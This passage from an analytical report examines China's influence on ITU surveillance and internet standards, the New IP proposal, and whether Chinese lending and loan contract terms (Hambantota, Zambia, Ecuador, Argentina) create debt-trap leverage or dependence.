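Study groups decide by consensus, which the ITU understands as the absence of sustained opposition from any important party. The chair judges whether a group has reached consensus. A determined minority can therefore block a proposal even when the country behind it has the support of dozens of other governments.

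*Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) puts the cost of taking part in standards committees at $300,000 a year per engineer for work and travel. Poorer countries send few people and often adopt standards that others have written.

The ITU also has rivals. An industry partnership called 3GPP writes the detailed specifications for mobile networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, maintains the internet's basic protocols. Governments don't vote in either. China prefers the ITU, where only governments can vote, while the United States favours bodies where companies and civil society also have a say.

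### When installed equipment becomes the standard

The other route is through equipment already installed, and it needs no committee vote. Suppose a phone company has bought its 4G base stations from Huawei and now wants 5G. Most early 5G networks relied on the existing 4G equipment to set up connections, and the two generations often worked together properly only if the same vendor had made both. Huawei therefore has an advantage over any competitor, even one with a cheaper product. A police force adding cameras to a safe city system similarly needs cameras that its existing analysis software can use.

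Formal standards usually weaken this advantage. A phone company can connect Huawei base stations to an Ericsson core network because 3GPP has specified the connection between them. For cameras, the industry forum ONVIF has published common interfaces since 2008 so that buyers can mix brands. By 2020 it had issued 22 service specifications, according to the ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*. Customers depend most on a vendor where no shared specification exists, or where it doesn't cover the functions they most want. An exporter that gets its proposal adopted at the ITU may therefore make it easier for its customers to switch vendors.

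Companies put so much effort into committees partly because a standard based on a company's existing product gives it a head start. Klotz explains that every company wants a standard close to its own technology, because its competitors then have to pay to adapt. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes a long Chinese effort to make international standards match how Chinese products already work. For example, a draft ITU standard for smart street lights closely resembled ZTE's Smart Street 2.0, according to a source quoted in Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*.

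A standard can also earn a company royalties. If complying with the standard requires the company's patented method, every manufacturer needs a licence from it. Standards bodies normally expect patent holders to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits what they can charge. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 per 5G phone, and it reported $560 million in licensing revenue for 2022. That is about 2 percent of the roughly $25 billion it spends on research and development each year, so patent royalties pay for very little of its work on AI.

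A vendor whose equipment has become the de facto standard benefits mainly from repeat orders. Their value depends on how much it would cost the host to switch suppliers, which a later section covers.

### Who writes the proposals

Klotz collected the contributions that members sent to the ITU's study groups between 2000 and September 2022. After removing those with no clear author, he had 49,076 from 807 governments, companies and other bodies. Chinese members wrote 35 percent of them, South Koreans 12 percent and Americans 9 percent. The United States had more contributors than China, 132 to 78, but the Chinese contributors averaged 217 contributions each, compared with 34 for the Americans. Huawei, ZTE and China's three big phone companies together wrote almost a quarter of the total.

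China's share of the contributions submitted to the ITU each year rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 31 percent in 2010. It was 33 percent in 2015, when the Digital Silk Road began, and 55 percent in 2021. Chinese firms were therefore already the most active group at the ITU before the programme began, though their share grew quickly afterwards.

Klotz's dataset counts proposals but doesn't show which ones the ITU adopted, and it counts a minor correction the same as a complete draft. China's share could also rise because American and European companies took more of their work to 3GPP and the IETF.

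### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, a report summarised in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The facial recognition draft required systems to store people's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. It also suggested uses such as checking employees' attendance and comparing the local population with a list of fugitives. Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy and not engineering. The companies expected to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and send it through the fast approval route.

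They did not succeed. The draft was very likely the ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), which a study group registered in November 2017. In 2020 the group moved it from the fast approval route to the slower one, which gives governments a formal say. In April 2021, 19 European countries and the European Union submitted *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), a paper named after the draft's ITU code, asking the group to end the work. Britain separately proposed deleting the draft. The group agreed that month to stop the work.

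Some later accounts missed that the ITU study group had abandoned its draft facial recognition standard. In June 2022, more than a year after that, Peterson and Hoffman wrote that China's facial recognition standards at the ITU "have been widely adopted across Africa, Asia, and the Middle East". They cited the 2019 *South China Morning Post* article, which said that developing countries often adopt ITU standards in general and described the facial recognition standard as an unfinished draft.

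Other surveillance standards did advance. The ITU (2021) summary of the April meeting lists three that the same group sent for approval, on the design of software-defined cameras, processing video close to the camera and testing surveillance networks. In December 2022 the ITU approved *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), a standard for cameras on 5G networks. All five of its listed supporters were Chinese, including Huawei and Dahua. In October 2025 an ITU study group put forward *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025).

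Dated public records, the middle grade of evidence, show that Chinese firms write international standards for surveillance equipment. But their most politically sensitive draft failed, and the approval of a camera standard doesn't mean that any host country has made it compulsory or bought Chinese cameras because of it.

### New IP

The Internet Protocol, or IP, gives every connected device an address and divides data into small packets, which the network forwards one by one. The IETF maintains TCP/IP, the set of protocols that includes IP. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a paper, "New IP, Shaping Future Network", to the ITU's advisory group on standards. They wanted the ITU to design a new protocol from the top down during its next study period, planned for 2021 to 2024.

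They argued that today's internet can't guarantee that data arrives fast enough for things like remote surgery and driverless cars. They also said that many different kinds of network would emerge, and that a new protocol should be able to connect them.

Critics feared that New IP would let governments control what people do online. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) describes this as the prevailing narrative about China's standards work, in which Beijing wants to replace the liberal values built into the internet with values that suit authoritarian governments. The concern is technically plausible, because a network that promises to deliver some packets on time needs to know more about what each packet is for, and an operator with that information can also slow down or block packets it dislikes. However, the proposal contained few details, so it is hard to say how much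 control it would have added.

The engineers and phone companies who opposed New IP had more practical objections. They argued that much of the technology was untested, that its supporters had not shown which problems the existing protocols could not solve, and that the IETF was already responsible for this work. ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, also argued that operators might have to replace expensive equipment before it had paid for itself, according to Drolet's summary in *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns*.

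The supporters then renamed the project Future Vertical Communication Networks, and Huawei and the Chinese phone companies submitted a paper on its "fundamental differences" from New IP. They asked two study groups, one on protocols and one on future networks, to take on two new Questions each.

In July 2020 ten African states sent the future networks group a joint statement of support. They were Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Senegal, South Sudan, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Burundi joined them in a parallel statement to the protocols group. The states said the new network could help with remote healthcare, farming, education, mining and tracking wild animals.

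By December, Senegal was no longer listed as a supporter. The opposing papers listed for that month's protocols meeting (ITU, 2020) include a joint one from 22 European countries, the European Union, ETNO, the mobile industry body GSMA and RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. The United States, Canada and Japan each submitted their own.

The protocols group met online on 18 December 2020, with 116 delegates from 34 countries. According to the ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting* (2020), they could not agree on the text of the new Questions, on whether to create them, on consulting the member states, or on continuing the discussion. The future networks group reached the same result that week. RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) concluded that all the options had been exhausted and that the topic had in effect "been put to rest".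 RIPE NCC was one of the objectors, but the ITU's summary supports its account.

The proposal failed even though the ITU's secretary-general at the time, Houlin Zhao, was a Chinese official whom Western governments had criticised for appearing to favour Huawei. In 2022 the member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him, by 139 votes to 25 over a Russian candidate. The vote came seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is weak evidence of what countries think of China's standards.

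Parts of New IP have reappeared in other forms. In June 2022, China asked an ITU development conference to endorse "IPv6+", a set of additions to the current version of the Internet Protocol. MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats IPv6+ as New IP's successor and mentions a report that Nokia and Cisco have adopted some of its core features, including segment routing, which divides a packet's route into segments. The report is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because Cisco engineers led the development of segment routing years before Huawei began to promote IPv6+. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA*, an opinion piece from September 2025, says that New IP still "lingers" in the study groups but cites no supporting document.

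IPv6+ could also spread without the ITU's approval. China Observers' *The Race for Cyberspace* argues that IPv6+ appeals to developing countries because Chinese equipment that supports it is cheaper and many of these countries already depend on Chinese networks. If enough operators turned on its features, IPv6+ might become a de facto standard there. This is a reasonable prediction, but counting the networks that use these features would give better evidence than counting the countries with Chinese equipment.

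### Did loans buy support for New IP?

Most of the African states that backed New IP had borrowed from China for digital projects. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) examines whether the loans and the support were connected.

The loan data came from a Johns Hopkins University database of Chinese loans to Africa, checked against news reports, company documents and government records in four languages. This produced 142 loans for projects such as fibre networks, data centres and video surveillance. The analysis includes only the 90 whose projects were complete or under way, since many announced loans come to nothing. African ministries had taken out 74 of these, and companies the other 16.

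China Exim Bank provided about 55 percent of the money. Huawei and ZTE formally provided about another 25 percent, but the China Development Bank probably funded it. Huawei was a contractor on 49 of the projects and ZTE on 22.

Tugendhat and Voo found "very little relationship" between borrowing and support for New IP. They report that eight of the ten states that signed the July 2020 statement had received loans, but that most borrowers did not sign. Ethiopia had borrowed just over $3.5 billion, far more than any other country, and stayed silent. South Sudan signed without having borrowed anything.

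The silence of most borrowers doesn't settle the matter, because borrowers could still have been more likely to sign than other countries were. Tugendhat and Voo don't make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their lists of countries. The one difficulty is Côte d'Ivoire, which had no loans according to their text but appears as a borrower in their charts.

| Share of states that signed | Borrowers | Non-borrowers |
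|---|---|---|
| All 54 African states, with Côte d'Ivoire as a borrower | 9 of 32 (28%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| All 54 African states, with Côte d'Ivoire as a non-borrower | 8 of 31 (26%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Only the 18 states active in the study group, with Côte d'Ivoire as a borrower | 9 of 15 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Only the 18 states active in the study group, with Côte d'Ivoire as a non-borrower | 8 of 14 (57%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

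Across the whole continent, borrowers were three to six times as likely to sign as non-borrowers. If loans made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the top row would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. That figure rises to about 16 percent if Côte d'Ivoire is counted as a non-borrower, so the statistical case for a connection depends on how one classifies a single country.

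Even a real connection might have an innocent explanation. A government with an active telecom ministry is probably more likely both to borrow for a network and to send people to the ITU. The lower half of the table partly allows for this by including only countries that submitted something to the study group between 2009 and 2020. The gap among these countries is much smaller, but the comparison means little because so few of them had not borrowed. Niger, South Sudan and Tanzania had never contributed to the group before they signed. Somebody may have recruited them, but there is no published account of who did.

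Tugendhat and Voo then treat loans as ruled out, but their test is too small to establish that. It covers one proposal and one continent, and it measures public statements instead of votes. It also misses most of Huawei's business in Africa, because large phone companies usually buy equipment without a Chinese loan. The larger study of UN General Assembly votes mentioned earlier did find an association with Chinese commercial finance, but it didn't concern technical standards. A vote on New IP by all the ITU's members would have been a much better test. Tugendhat and Voo expected one in March 2022, but the study groups had already dropped the proposal.

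Their own explanation is that China was "pushing on an open door". Some African governments may have liked the idea of a network that gave states more control, regardless of how much they owed Chinese banks. Nigeria, which signed the statement, banned Twitter in June 2021. This explanation fits the facts at least as well as the idea that China bought the governments' support.

African support also mattered less than one might expect from the continent's 54 votes at the ITU, because a study group that works by consensus doesn't count votes. African states also rarely take part in the detailed work. They submitted fewer than 70 of the roughly 3,900 contributions to the future networks group between 2009 and 2020, while China submitted almost half.

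Tugendhat and Voo also find that China lent more for African digital projects before it launched the Digital Silk Road than afterwards. Projects with Chinese contractors received $8,947 million in loans from 2000 to 2014 and $1,739 million from 2015 to 2018. The first period is much longer, but the yearly average also fell by 27 percent, from $596 million to $435 million.

Ethiopia accounts for most of that difference. Its loans all date from before 2015, and without them the earlier average drops to about $363 million a year, which is lower than the later one. The paper's totals are also inconsistent by $451 million, enough to reverse the comparison again. It is therefore safer to conclude that the Digital Silk Road brought no clear increase in lending to Africa than that lending fell. Tugendhat and Voo suggest that the initiative may have been largely a new name for what China was already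 doing.

### The Beijing Effect

*The Beijing Effect* (2021), by the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, argues that China's approach to data could also spread through the decisions of host governments, without any vote at the ITU. The title alludes to the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way European rules spread because companies that want to sell in Europe often find it easier to follow those rules everywhere.

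Erie and Streinz describe a push from China and a pull from host governments. Chinese companies supply cables, networks and data centres that work in certain ways and fit well with other Chinese products. Host governments want "data sovereignty", meaning control over the data produced in their countries, and they see that China has achieved this and try to do the same. A data centre inside the country makes it practical to require local storage, and Chinese firms offer to build one at a price the government can afford.

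Erie and Streinz, like Gagliardone, see the host government as an active participant with its own aims. They also warn that the host may escape its dependence on American cloud companies only to become dependent on a Chinese supplier.

There are signs that China's approach to governing the internet and data attracts other governments. In 2017 a Tanzanian deputy minister publicly praised China for blocking foreign social media and replacing them with its own. In 2021 Senegal's president ordered the government's data moved to a new centre that Huawei had built (covered in a later section). Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law resembles the one China had brought into force a year earlier. It can require foreign internet companies to store data in Vietnam and open an office there.

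But Vietnam fits the theory poorly, because it seems to have borrowed a Chinese legal idea without needing Chinese infrastructure. At the time, its phone companies were avoiding Huawei's equipment in their new 5G networks, partly because of the country's long-standing distrust of China.

Many countries with a great deal of Chinese infrastructure have instead borrowed their data protection laws from Europe. Kenya and Uganda passed laws in 2019, Zambia and Rwanda in 2021 and Nigeria in 2023, all drawing heavily on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These laws require a legal basis for using personal data, give people the right to see and correct it, and set up an authority to enforce the rules. The GDPR encourages imitation because it restricts transfers of Europeans' data to countries that don't protect it adequately. African companies that want to process data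 for European customers therefore have a reason to want a similar law at home.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also borrows many features from the EU's GDPR, so an African law may resemble a Chinese one only because both drew on the GDPR.

A government can also combine the two approaches. Rwanda's law follows the GDPR in most respects but requires organisations to store personal data inside the country unless the regulator allows otherwise. That rule looks more like China's, but many governments want to keep data at home, so Rwanda could have arrived at it independently. A European-style law also does not necessarily limit the police. Rules specifically for public cameras are rare in Africa, so a country that regulates its companies under such a law may still place few limits on the use of its Chinese-built cameras.

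The Beijing Effect explains why governments want local data centres more convincingly than it explains the laws they pass. To show that Chinese infrastructure changes a country's laws, a study would need to compare buyers with similar countries that did not buy, before and after the purchases, and find that the buyers adopted Chinese-style rules more often. The examples above show only that some governments admire parts of the Chinese model and that some of those governments also buy Chinese equipment.

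## Loans, the debt-trap claim and its rebuttals

Chinese loans did not clearly win African support for New IP, but a lender may gain far more when a borrower cannot repay. A debt trap is the alleged practice of lending a country more than it can repay in order to take its assets or obtain political concessions. If China lends this way, a government that borrows to build a phone network could lose the network.

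The claim became famous through a January 2017 newspaper column by Brahma Chellaney, a strategic analyst in New Delhi. Chellaney (2017) wrote that huge Chinese loans were ensnaring governments in "a debt trap that leaves them vulnerable to China's influence". He thought China benefited when the projects lost money, because a heavier debt gave it more leverage. His main example was Sri Lanka, which had agreed to sell China most of a loss-making port at Hambantota. That December, after the deal was complete, he wrote in The Strategist that it proved debt-trap diplomacy worked (*China's creditor imperialism*, 2017). In 2018 the US vice-president, Mike Pence, accused China of using Sri Lanka's debt to establish a military base there.

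For the claim to be true of a particular loan, the lender must intend the borrower to default, or at least expect a default and welcome it. The borrower must then fail to pay, and the lender must take an asset or a concession that the borrower would otherwise have refused to give. In his column, Chellaney is vague about the lender's intention. He writes that failing projects are "in a sense" better for China, but he does not say that China plans the failures.

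### Hambantota

Sri Lankan politicians had wanted a deep harbour at Hambantota since the 1970s. In *Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’*, Jones and Hameiri (2020) trace the idea to the father of Mahinda Rajapaksa, who came from the area and became president in 2005. An early feasibility study judged the site unsuitable, but in 2006 the Danish consultancy Rambøll found that a first phase could pay for itself. The government approved the port in 2007 and looked for lenders. It apparently approached India too, but only China agreed to lend.

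China Harbour, a Chinese state construction company, had encouraged the government to apply. It offered free feasibility studies, exaggerated the likely benefits and lobbied to turn a modest plan for a fishing harbour into a huge project. China Exim Bank then made six loans.

| Year | Loan ($ million) | Interest rate | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 307 | 6.3% | 15 |
| 2009 | 77 | Not known | 15 |
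| 2012 | 600 | 2% | 13 |
| 2012 | 158 | 2%, plus fees | 19 |
| 2012 | 51 | 4.69%, plus fees | 15 |
| 2013 | 147 | 6.3% | 20 |

The loans total $1.34 billion. The first loan's date is probably wrong, since the government did not approve the port until 2007.

The port opened in 2010, in time for Rajapaksa's birthday, with a large rock still blocking the entrance. In 2016 only 281 ships called there. The port earned $11.8 million that year and cost $10 million to operate, which left $1.8 million for loan repayments of $67.5 million.

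By then Rajapaksa had lost an election, and the new government was so short of dollars that it had turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The government tried and failed to lease the port to Japanese and Indian firms, and also lobbied hard in China. According to a Sri Lankan minister, President Xi Jinping declined to provide aid or take a majority stake but promised to help find an investor. In July 2017 China Merchants Port, a Chinese state-owned company, agreed to pay $973.7 million for 85 percent of a new company that would run the port for 99 years, and promised to invest another $146.3 million. Sri Lanka's ports authority still owns the port.

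Sri Lanka used the money to build up its foreign currency reserves and repay other debts, mostly to Western lenders. It still owed China Exim Bank for the port, although the treasury took over the debt from the ports authority. Chellaney was therefore wrong when he said in December 2017 that the lease would cut Sri Lanka's debt to China by $1.1 billion.

There is little sign that China intended Sri Lanka to default. The project originated in Sri Lanka, and China Harbour had an ordinary reason to promote it, because a construction company earns its fee whether or not ships use the port. Jones and Hameiri rely heavily on Sri Lankan ministers and diplomats, who would be unlikely to admit that they fell into a trap. But they also cite American embassy cables from 2006 and 2007, long before anyone made the accusation. The cables describe Rajapaksa choosing large projects to win praise, and two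 Chinese companies each recruiting a different brother of his to help it win the contract. In one cable, diplomats warned that the port could end up empty. If they could foresee that, the Chinese bank could have too, so the loans look careless.

Sri Lanka did not default until 2022, five years after it leased the port, and China was not its main creditor at the time of the lease. At the end of 2016, Chinese lenders held about 9 percent of the government's foreign debt, while bondholders and other private lenders held 44 percent. These figures exclude loans to state companies such as the ports authority, so they probably understate China's share. Adding all $1.34 billion of the port loans would raise that share to about 13 percent, and other state companies' debts might raise it further.

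The third part of the claim has more truth in it. A Chinese state company gained control of the port for 99 years from a government that badly needed dollars, although China did not seize it. Sri Lankan officials reportedly said that the company disputed the port's valuation and also demanded 15,000 acres for an industrial zone. The company could use Sri Lanka's need for dollars to drive a hard bargain even if it had done nothing to cause that need.

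Jones and Hameiri also wrote in 2020 that Chinese naval vessels could not use the port and that there was no sign of military activity. In August 2022 a Chinese ship that tracks satellites and missiles docked there despite India's objections. Their statement was too confident, though Sri Lanka approved the visit, which is very different from hosting a naval base.

### The rebuttals, and a borrower that did default

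Deborah Brautigam, a specialist on Chinese lending at Johns Hopkins University, has been the best-known critic of the debt-trap claim. *A critical look at Chinese 'debt-trap diplomacy'* (Brautigam, 2020) describes it as a meme that began in an Indian think tank and spread through the media, intelligence circles and Western governments within a year. How a claim spreads is little evidence of whether it is true, but Brautigam had also examined China's lending itself. In a ChinaFile discussion, she drew on more than 3,000 Chinese infrastructure projects to dispute the idea that China lends in order to take strategic assets.

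In February 2021 Brautigam and Meg Rithmire of Harvard argued in *The Atlantic* that the Hambantota story was wrong, that Chinese banks were willing to restructure loans, and that these banks had never seized an asset from a country that could not pay.

Jones and Hameiri add that China's lending system is too disorganised to carry out the kind of plan the debt-trap claim requires. More than 20 agencies may discuss a large project. The banks have few staff abroad and depend on information from the borrower and the construction company, both of which want the loan approved. If the borrower's government guarantees repayment and a state insurer covers the risk, a bank may lend for a bad project without expecting to gain from its failure.

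In Malaysia, the other country critics most often cite, Jones and Hameiri find that Prime Minister Najib Razak initiated the deals. He offered Chinese companies inflated contracts for a railway and two pipelines so that some of the money could rescue 1MDB, a state fund from which billions of dollars had gone missing. The IMF judged Malaysia's public debt manageable at the time. Chinese officials who helped arrange such a deal would have been assisting a cover-up, which is a serious charge but different from the claim that China set a debt trap.

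The argument about disorganisation is convincing against the claim that China has a long-term plan to cause defaults. It is less convincing against the claim that China might exploit a default once it happens, since that requires only one bank or ministry to see an opportunity. The best evidence on whether China would do so comes from a country that defaulted.

Zambia borrowed heavily from China under President Edgar Lungu. In 2018 John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, warned that China was about to take over Zambia's national power company to collect on its loans (Pearls and Irritations, *Why the Western narrative of China’s ‘debt trap diplomacy’ is another big lie*). Zambia defaulted in November 2020, but China did not take over the power company.

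*Zambia Chinese Development Finance, 2000-2023* (Sickell, Escobar and Pandey, 2026) reports that China had already stopped making new loans to Zambia in 2019, and that China Exim Bank halted payments for a half-built airport when the borrower fell behind. Zambia unilaterally cancelled what remained of 14 Chinese loans. China and France then co-chaired a committee of creditor governments, the first time China had formally taken part in such a group.

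In June 2023 the committee agreed to restructure $6.3 billion of Zambia's debt, including $4.1 billion owed to China Exim Bank. Zambia would repay no principal until mid-2026 and pay only 1 percent interest for the first 14 years. In 2024 two other Chinese state banks agreed in principle to similar terms for another $1.5 billion.

These terms were generous by China Exim Bank's standards, but Zambia did not sign the final agreements with Chinese lenders until October 2025, nearly five years after it defaulted. A government waiting to restructure its debt finds it hard to borrow from anyone, so a creditor that delays can do a lot of damage without seizing any assets.

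China may also have gained in less visible ways. In November 2025, a month after Zambia signed the agreements, Premier Li Qiang visited the country and the two governments signed deals on minerals and a railway. From January 2026 Zambia accepted mining taxes in Chinese currency. Sickell and colleagues do not present these as given in return for debt relief, and Zambia, which sells a lot of copper to China, might have agreed to them anyway.

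In May 2026 Zambia turned down an American offer of up to $2 billion in health grants because, its officials said, the offer depended on access to mineral rights. A donor can therefore try to use a country's financial need to win a concession without having lent it anything.

Pádraig Carmody, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, agrees with Brautigam that the debt-trap story is largely unjustified, but argues in *Dependence not debt-trap diplomacy* (2020) that African countries are becoming more dependent on China. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and loan contracts provide some of the best evidence for it.

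### What the contracts allow

For years the two sides argued about Chinese loan contracts that almost nobody had read. Gelpern, Horn and colleagues found 100 of them for *How China Lends* (2021), in government registers, parliamentary websites and other public sources. The contracts covered $36.6 billion in loans to 24 countries between 2000 and 2020, and the two policy banks had signed 84 of them.

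For comparison, the researchers used 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders, because Cameroon was the only developing country that had published all its project loans. One country's contracts are a narrow basis, but lenders tend to use the same standard forms everywhere, and the main findings held when the researchers compared Chinese and other loans to Cameroon alone.

| Share of contracts with each term | Any confidentiality clause | Repayment secured on income or accounts | Cross-default clause |
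|---|---|---|---|
| China Development Bank | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| China Exim Bank | 43% | 22% | 100% |
| Commercial banks | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| OECD aid donors | 33% (all government lenders) | 7% | 62% |
| Other government lenders | 33% (all government lenders) | 0% | 43% |
| Multilateral lenders, such as the World Bank | 39% | 1% | 11% |

The China Development Bank figures come from only eight contracts, so 75 percent means six loans.

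The column on confidentiality understates the differences between the lenders. The Chinese clauses oblige the borrower to keep all the terms, and sometimes the loan's existence, secret unless the law requires disclosure, whereas most of the other lenders' clauses oblige the lender to protect the borrower's information. Only two of Cameroon's 142 contracts, both with the French development agency, had clauses comparable to the Chinese ones. Every China Exim Bank contract in the sample after 2014 has such a clause, compared with one of the 37 before then.

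Secrecy makes it harder for citizens to know what their government owes, and for other creditors to judge what it can afford. It can also give the lender grounds to complain if the terms leak. When journalists published a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan to Ecuador, the China Development Bank complained to the government, demanded an investigation into the leak and implied that future loans were at risk.

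An earlier loan to Ecuador illustrates how a revenue account works. In 2010 the China Development Bank lent the finance ministry $1 billion. Ecuador's state oil company agreed to sell at least 15,000 barrels of crude a day, plus fuel oil, to PetroChina, a Chinese state company. PetroChina deposited its payments in the Ecuadorian company's account at the bank. Even without a court order or a default, the bank could deduct whatever Ecuador owed, on this loan or any other, before Ecuador could withdraw the money.

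Other lenders have occasionally done something similar. When the United States made an emergency loan to Mexico in the mid-1990s, it required Mexico to pass its oil revenue through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But Mexico could withdraw the money as long as it kept up its payments. Gelpern and colleagues found only three comparable accounts in Cameroon's 142 contracts.

The clauses on ending a loan give the Chinese banks their most obvious means of political pressure. A cross-default clause, which commercial banks always include too, lets a lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower defaults on a loan from somebody else. More than 90 percent of the Chinese contracts also let the lender cancel the loan and demand repayment after a significant change of law or policy in either country. That clause is standard in commercial lending as well, but the Chinese banks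 are owned by a state that can trigger it by changing its own policy.

Every China Development Bank contract treats a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. About half also treat certain actions against Chinese companies in the borrowing country as a default, even if those companies have nothing to do with the loan. None of the comparison contracts links default to the treatment of unrelated companies.

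A Chinese bank has used such a clause in at least one documented case. Chinese banks had lent Argentina $4.7 billion for two dams, and the China Development Bank had lent it $2 billion for a railway. When a new Argentine government tried to cancel the dams on environmental grounds, the bank threatened to cancel the railway loan. The government soon changed its mind. This is close to a measured effect, the highest grade of evidence, although Argentina may have had other reasons to keep the dams. It is better evidence of control than anything that happened at Hambantota, and the bank could make its threat without Argentina defaulting.

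Gelpern and colleagues did not study enforcement systematically, so they cannot say how often Chinese banks make such threats. Some of the terms would probably fail in a major Western court. One example is a clause in nearly three quarters of the contracts that forbids the borrower to include the loan in a joint restructuring with the Paris Club, a group of mainly Western creditor governments. Zambia's restructuring, in which China sat on a joint committee, suggests that China does not always insist on dealing with borrowers alone.

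### Cash as collateral

The study of 100 contracts left open how common these accounts were in Chinese lending as a whole. Four years later, *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) examined loans that Chinese state lenders made to governments and state-backed borrowers in developing countries between 2000 and 2021. It found that 620 of the loans, worth $418 billion or 46 percent of the total by value, were secured. The China Development Bank had secured 68 percent of its lending and China Exim Bank 23 percent.

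Revenue accounts that the lenders control back 79 percent of the secured lending, while land and buildings back only 5 percent. More than 60 percent of the secured lending relies on income unrelated to the project, typically from the country's main export, so cocoa exports might repay a loan for a power station. In 14 countries with detailed records, most of them poor exporters of raw materials, the cash in these accounts averaged more than a fifth of annual payments on public foreign debt.

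A bank that holds a borrower's export earnings has little reason to want a default, since it gets paid as long as the oil or cocoa keeps selling. This undermines the idea that China lends in the hope of seizing ports. But holding the earnings also gives the bank power over the borrower from the first day of the loan, because the government cannot spend the money in the account on salaries or medicine, and its other creditors cannot reach it.

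Gelpern and colleagues do not claim that only China lends in this way. Private lenders have long used similar accounts to finance oil fields and mines, and too little is known about other lenders for a worldwide comparison. The unusual feature is that one industry's exports secure government loans for something else.

### When the borrowed asset is digital

A digital network makes poor collateral. A port may be useful for a century, but telecom equipment wears out or becomes obsolete in perhaps ten years, often before the borrower has repaid the loan. Papua New Guinea's data centre was outdated within a few years of completion, but this did not reduce the debt. A bank that seized a country's base stations would also need radio licences, engineers and customers to earn anything from them. The network usually earns local currency, while the loan is often in dollars or yuan.

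Digital loans are also small compared with the rest of China's lending. Chinese banks lent $14.8 billion for Huawei projects between 1997 and 2019. That is about 1.6 percent of the $911 billion that Gelpern and colleagues count in loans to governments and state-backed borrowers, and about 0.7 percent of the $2.2 trillion in loans and grants to rich and poor countries in AidData's *Chasing China* (2025). These comparisons are rough because the periods differ and the Huawei figure omits ZTE and other vendors. Doubling the figure to account for them would still leave digital loans at little more than 3 percent of the $911 billion.

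Digital projects made up a larger share of Chinese lending in Zambia. China Exim Bank agreed to lend $232 million for digital television and $333 million for the second phase of the national technology programme. AidData also records a loan of between $281 million and $302 million for mobile phone towers. Together the three loans make up roughly 7 percent of the $12.7 billion that Chinese lenders committed to the country. Including the first phase of the technology programme would raise the share to at most about 10 percent. Energy, transport and mining account for about 70 percent of Chinese finance there. AidData lists the $333 million loan as cancelled, so some of the digital money never arrived.

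A loan can be small for a country but too large for the project that is meant to repay it. With equal annual payments, the cost is:

annual payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the interest rate and n the number of payments. Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 2 percent. During a five-year grace period it pays only the interest, $2 million a year. It then repays the loan in 15 equal annual payments:

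$100 million × 0.02 / (1 − 1.02^(−15)) = $7.8 million a year

The borrower pays about $127 million over 20 years. If the interest rate were 6.3 percent, as on the first Hambantota loan, each of the 15 payments would be about $10.5 million.

Most governments can manage a payment of $7.8 million a year, but a single project may not be able to. Hambantota port's revenue in 2016 was $11.8 million, so the payment would have equalled two thirds of its revenue and more than four times what was left after operating costs. The port's actual repayments that year were almost six times its revenue.

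### Zambia's television network

Zambia's television loan had almost the same terms as the example. According to AidData, it carried 2 percent interest, a five-year grace period and a 20-year maturity. In September 2015 the government hired StarTimes, a Chinese pay-television company, to replace the country's analogue broadcasting with a digital system for $273 million. In December 2016 China Exim Bank agreed to finance 85 percent of the cost. The government could not find the remaining 15 percent, so StarTimes lent it the money.

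The system belongs partly to a joint venture called TopStar, which carries television signals and collects subscriptions. StarTimes, a Chinese company, owns 60 percent of TopStar for the first 25 years, and the state broadcaster, the Zambia National Broadcasting Corporation (ZNBC), owns 40 percent. StarTimes lent ZNBC the $400,000 for its share. After 25 years, StarTimes's stake is due to fall to 30 percent, with the rest going to Zambian institutions and the public.

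Zambia pledged the revenue from the new system and all of ZNBC's income as security, to be paid into two restricted accounts. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia's digital migration given US$273m boost* reported that TopStar would collect the broadcaster's advertising and tower rental revenue for as long as the loan lasted. This gave a company with a Chinese majority owner a role in collecting income that the state broadcaster had promised to service the debt.

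TopStar was supposed to charge households $3 a month for a basic package. On the terms in the worked example, a $232 million loan costs about $18 million a year after the grace period. TopStar would need roughly 500,000 households paying every month to cover the loan payments, with nothing left for staff, electricity or repairs. The plan also promised half-price packages for poor families and two free channels for people who did not pay.

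Zambia's auditor general found that the government had borrowed the money without a repayment plan and missed the first interest payment, according to media reports cited in 256 Business News' *StarTimes in $200m riddle with Zambian broadcaster*. The finance ministry had passed the loan on to the two companies, and by December 2022 they owed it $20.9 million in late payments. Inspectors visited four of the new provincial studios in 2020, more than a year after the official handover. Two had no equipment installed and work on the other two had stalled.

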